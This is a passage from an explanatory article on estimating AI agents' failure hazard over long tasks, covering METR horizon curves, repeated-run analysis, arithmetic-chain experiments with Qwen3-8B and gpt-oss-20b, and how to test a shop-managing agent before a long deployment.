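With a falling hazard, the agent is less reliable on short tasks and more reliable on long ones. However, METR's log-logistic curve fitted the data slightly better than the Weibull, and its 99% horizon is about 20 times as long. Ord concluded that horizons at 99% reliability are deeply uncertain.

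### How constant hazards can look like a falling one

A horizon curve can look as if the hazard falls over time even if no task's hazard does. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy, with a constant hazard of 0.2% a minute, and half are hard, with a constant hazard of 5% a minute.

| Task length | Success in one run | Success in both of two runs | Hazard suggested by the one-run curve, per minute |
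|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 79% | 66% | 2.0% |
| 20 minutes | 66% | 53% | 1.5% |
| 40 minutes | 53% | 44% | 0.8% |
| 80 minutes | 44% | 36% | 0.3% |
| 160 minutes | 36% | 26% | 0.2% |

The hazard in the last column falls by a factor of ten because the agent fails nearly all the longer hard tasks, so its remaining successes are mostly on easy ones. A curve through the second column would make the agent seem less likely to fail the further it got into a task, although its risk within each task stayed constant. Ord warned about this effect in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

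Zhao proved that if a Weibull curve fitted to many tasks has a shape of 0.6, the shape within each task could be 0.6 or any higher number, including those above 1, given a suitable spread of difficulty. A similar result holds for METR's log-logistic curve, except that a steep enough curve rules out a falling hazard. More tasks would make the curve more precise but wouldn't resolve this ambiguity.

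### What a second run adds

Running each task twice shows how much tasks differ in difficulty. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard, an agent that succeeded half the time would succeed in both runs on a quarter of the tasks. If it could always do half the tasks and never do the others, it would succeed in both runs on half of them.

Zhao's formula connects this agreement with the hazard. If S(t) is the success rate in one run on tasks of length *t*, the chance of succeeding in both of two runs is

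S(2^(1/*k*) × t).

With a constant hazard, the chance that two runs of a task both succeed equals the chance of succeeding in one run of a task twice as long. In the table above, each figure in the third column therefore matches the figure one row down in the second. If the hazard rises, the single task with the same chance of success is less than twice as long, and if it falls, more than twice as long.

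More agreement between runs means that tasks vary more in difficulty, and this variation flattens the overall curve. The success rate on tasks of any one difficulty must therefore fall faster than the overall curve does, which suggests a rising hazard.

Zhao applied the method to two sets of METR's data, and in the main analyses no model's repeated runs showed a falling hazard. The results suggested a rising hazard for all five leading models in the older data, and for three of the five leading models with enough suitable runs in the newer data. But when Zhao used only tasks for which METR had timed people rather than estimated the time, none of the ten leading models in the newer data gave a clear result.

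Runs launched together may also fail at similar times because they share a technical fault, which would wrongly suggest a rising hazard. Zhao therefore compared runs from different batches where possible, but this can't rule out a fault that affects every batch.

### Are the first steps equally hard?

The formula describes what happens during a task only if the first hour of a four-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Suppose agents complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 40% of four-hour tasks. If 80% also get through the first hour of the longer task and half of those fail later, the hazard is roughly constant. If only 45% get through the first hour and nearly all of them finish, the hazard falls steeply. Both cases produce the same final results, so they can't be distinguished from those results alone.

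Zhao directly tested the assumption that a task's length doesn't affect accuracy on its first steps. In all four experiments, the first steps were less accurate when the task was longer. The models started with a number and calculated each new value from the last one, using two lists of coefficients. The shorter task was exactly the first half of the longer one. Each experiment used 100 new puzzles, with eight runs at each length.

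| Experiment | Model | Number of steps | Drop in runs with every shared step right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 points |
| 2, more random word choice | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 14.0 points |
| 2, recommended settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 12.8 points |
| 3 | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 points |
| 4 | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 points |

In the first experiment, 87% of runs got the first 24 steps right when the task ended there, compared with 72% when it continued to step 48. In the second experiment, with the recommended settings, the task's length did not affect the first six steps. Most of the difference came in steps 19 to 24, where the failure rate was 1.8% when the task was about to end and 13.4% when it continued.

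Zhao tested the longer lists separately in the third experiment. Giving Qwen3-8B the longer lists but asking for only 24 values lowered its success rate by 11.5 points, although the lists added just 144 tokens. For gpt-oss-20b, asking for more values also seemed to matter. Some of its drop came from runs without a readable answer, but 22.8 of the 31.5 points would remain even if all of those runs had the shared steps right.

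The failed assumption can distort the estimated hazard. For the second experiment at the recommended settings, *k* was about 7.5 when estimated from final results alone and about 4.2 when estimated from errors within the longer runs. The hazard rose over time in both estimates, but the rate of increase estimated from final results seems to have been too high.

Checkpoints within the longer runs gave further evidence of a rising hazard. In all four experiments, the hazard was higher in the second half than in the first for at least some puzzles. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half as a new task, starting from the correct value, its error rate returned to that of the short task. A similar step for a shop agent would be to restart it with verified figures for cash and stock, but an arithmetic puzzle is weak evidence about how well that would work.

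Neither model used tools, and the experiments don't show whether METR's longer tasks are harder from the start. In a shop test, the operator can make the first steps equally hard by giving the test agent the same instructions, tools and opening stock as the live one. It's also best not to mention an end date, because an agent that expects to close in 30 days might sensibly stop reordering in the last week.

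### What a test needs before a long deployment

At least some test runs should last as long as the planned deployment. Without any assumption about the hazard, 20 clean runs of 100 days show only that at least 86% of shops reach day 100. Shorter tests can miss later failures, as in Mittal's chain task, where Qwen2.5-72B's perfect results on short chains did not predict how often it would fail on long ones.

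If a year-long test isn't possible, the operator can start a new agent with the notes, database and stock of a shop that has already run for a year. Synthetic records can also work if they contain realistic errors and outdated entries. Either method tests the agent under late-run conditions, but leaves out shops that would have failed earlier.

Engineers also shorten tests by increasing the stress on a product. For an agent, this could mean more deliveries per day or a smaller memory that needs summarising more often. NIST warns against stress so high that it causes failures that would never happen in normal use. For example, an agent whose memory can't hold one day's orders will fail, but we learn little from this about how it would perform in the live shop. NIST also recommends a separate forecast for each kind of failure. In the shop, extra deliveries might make misunderstandings happen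 sooner without affecting how fast prices go out of date.

The test also has to produce some failures. At a hazard of 0.15% a day, ten failures would take about 6,700 run-days. For a gradual decline, the operator should let some runs continue until they reach the limit, then compare the actual dates with those the early trend predicted. NIST recommends this kind of comparison because a trend can fit the data well and still disagree with actual failures.

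Zhao recommends recording whether each run is still correct at fixed checkpoints, and running some of the same tasks at two lengths. For an agent managing a shop, the checkpoints could be monthly comparisons of its notes with its bank balance and stock. Before paying for any runs, the operator can try the plan on simulated data with a known decline or hazard, as NIST suggests. If the analysis can't recover that decline or hazard, the test needs more or longer runs.

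The operator can also keep testing after the live shop opens. If 20 test shops start two months earlier and stay open, a problem that begins on day 150 will probably appear in some of them while the live shop is on day 90. The test shops must have the same model, tools and instructions as the live one, and the operator would need to start a new group of them after any change to the live agent.
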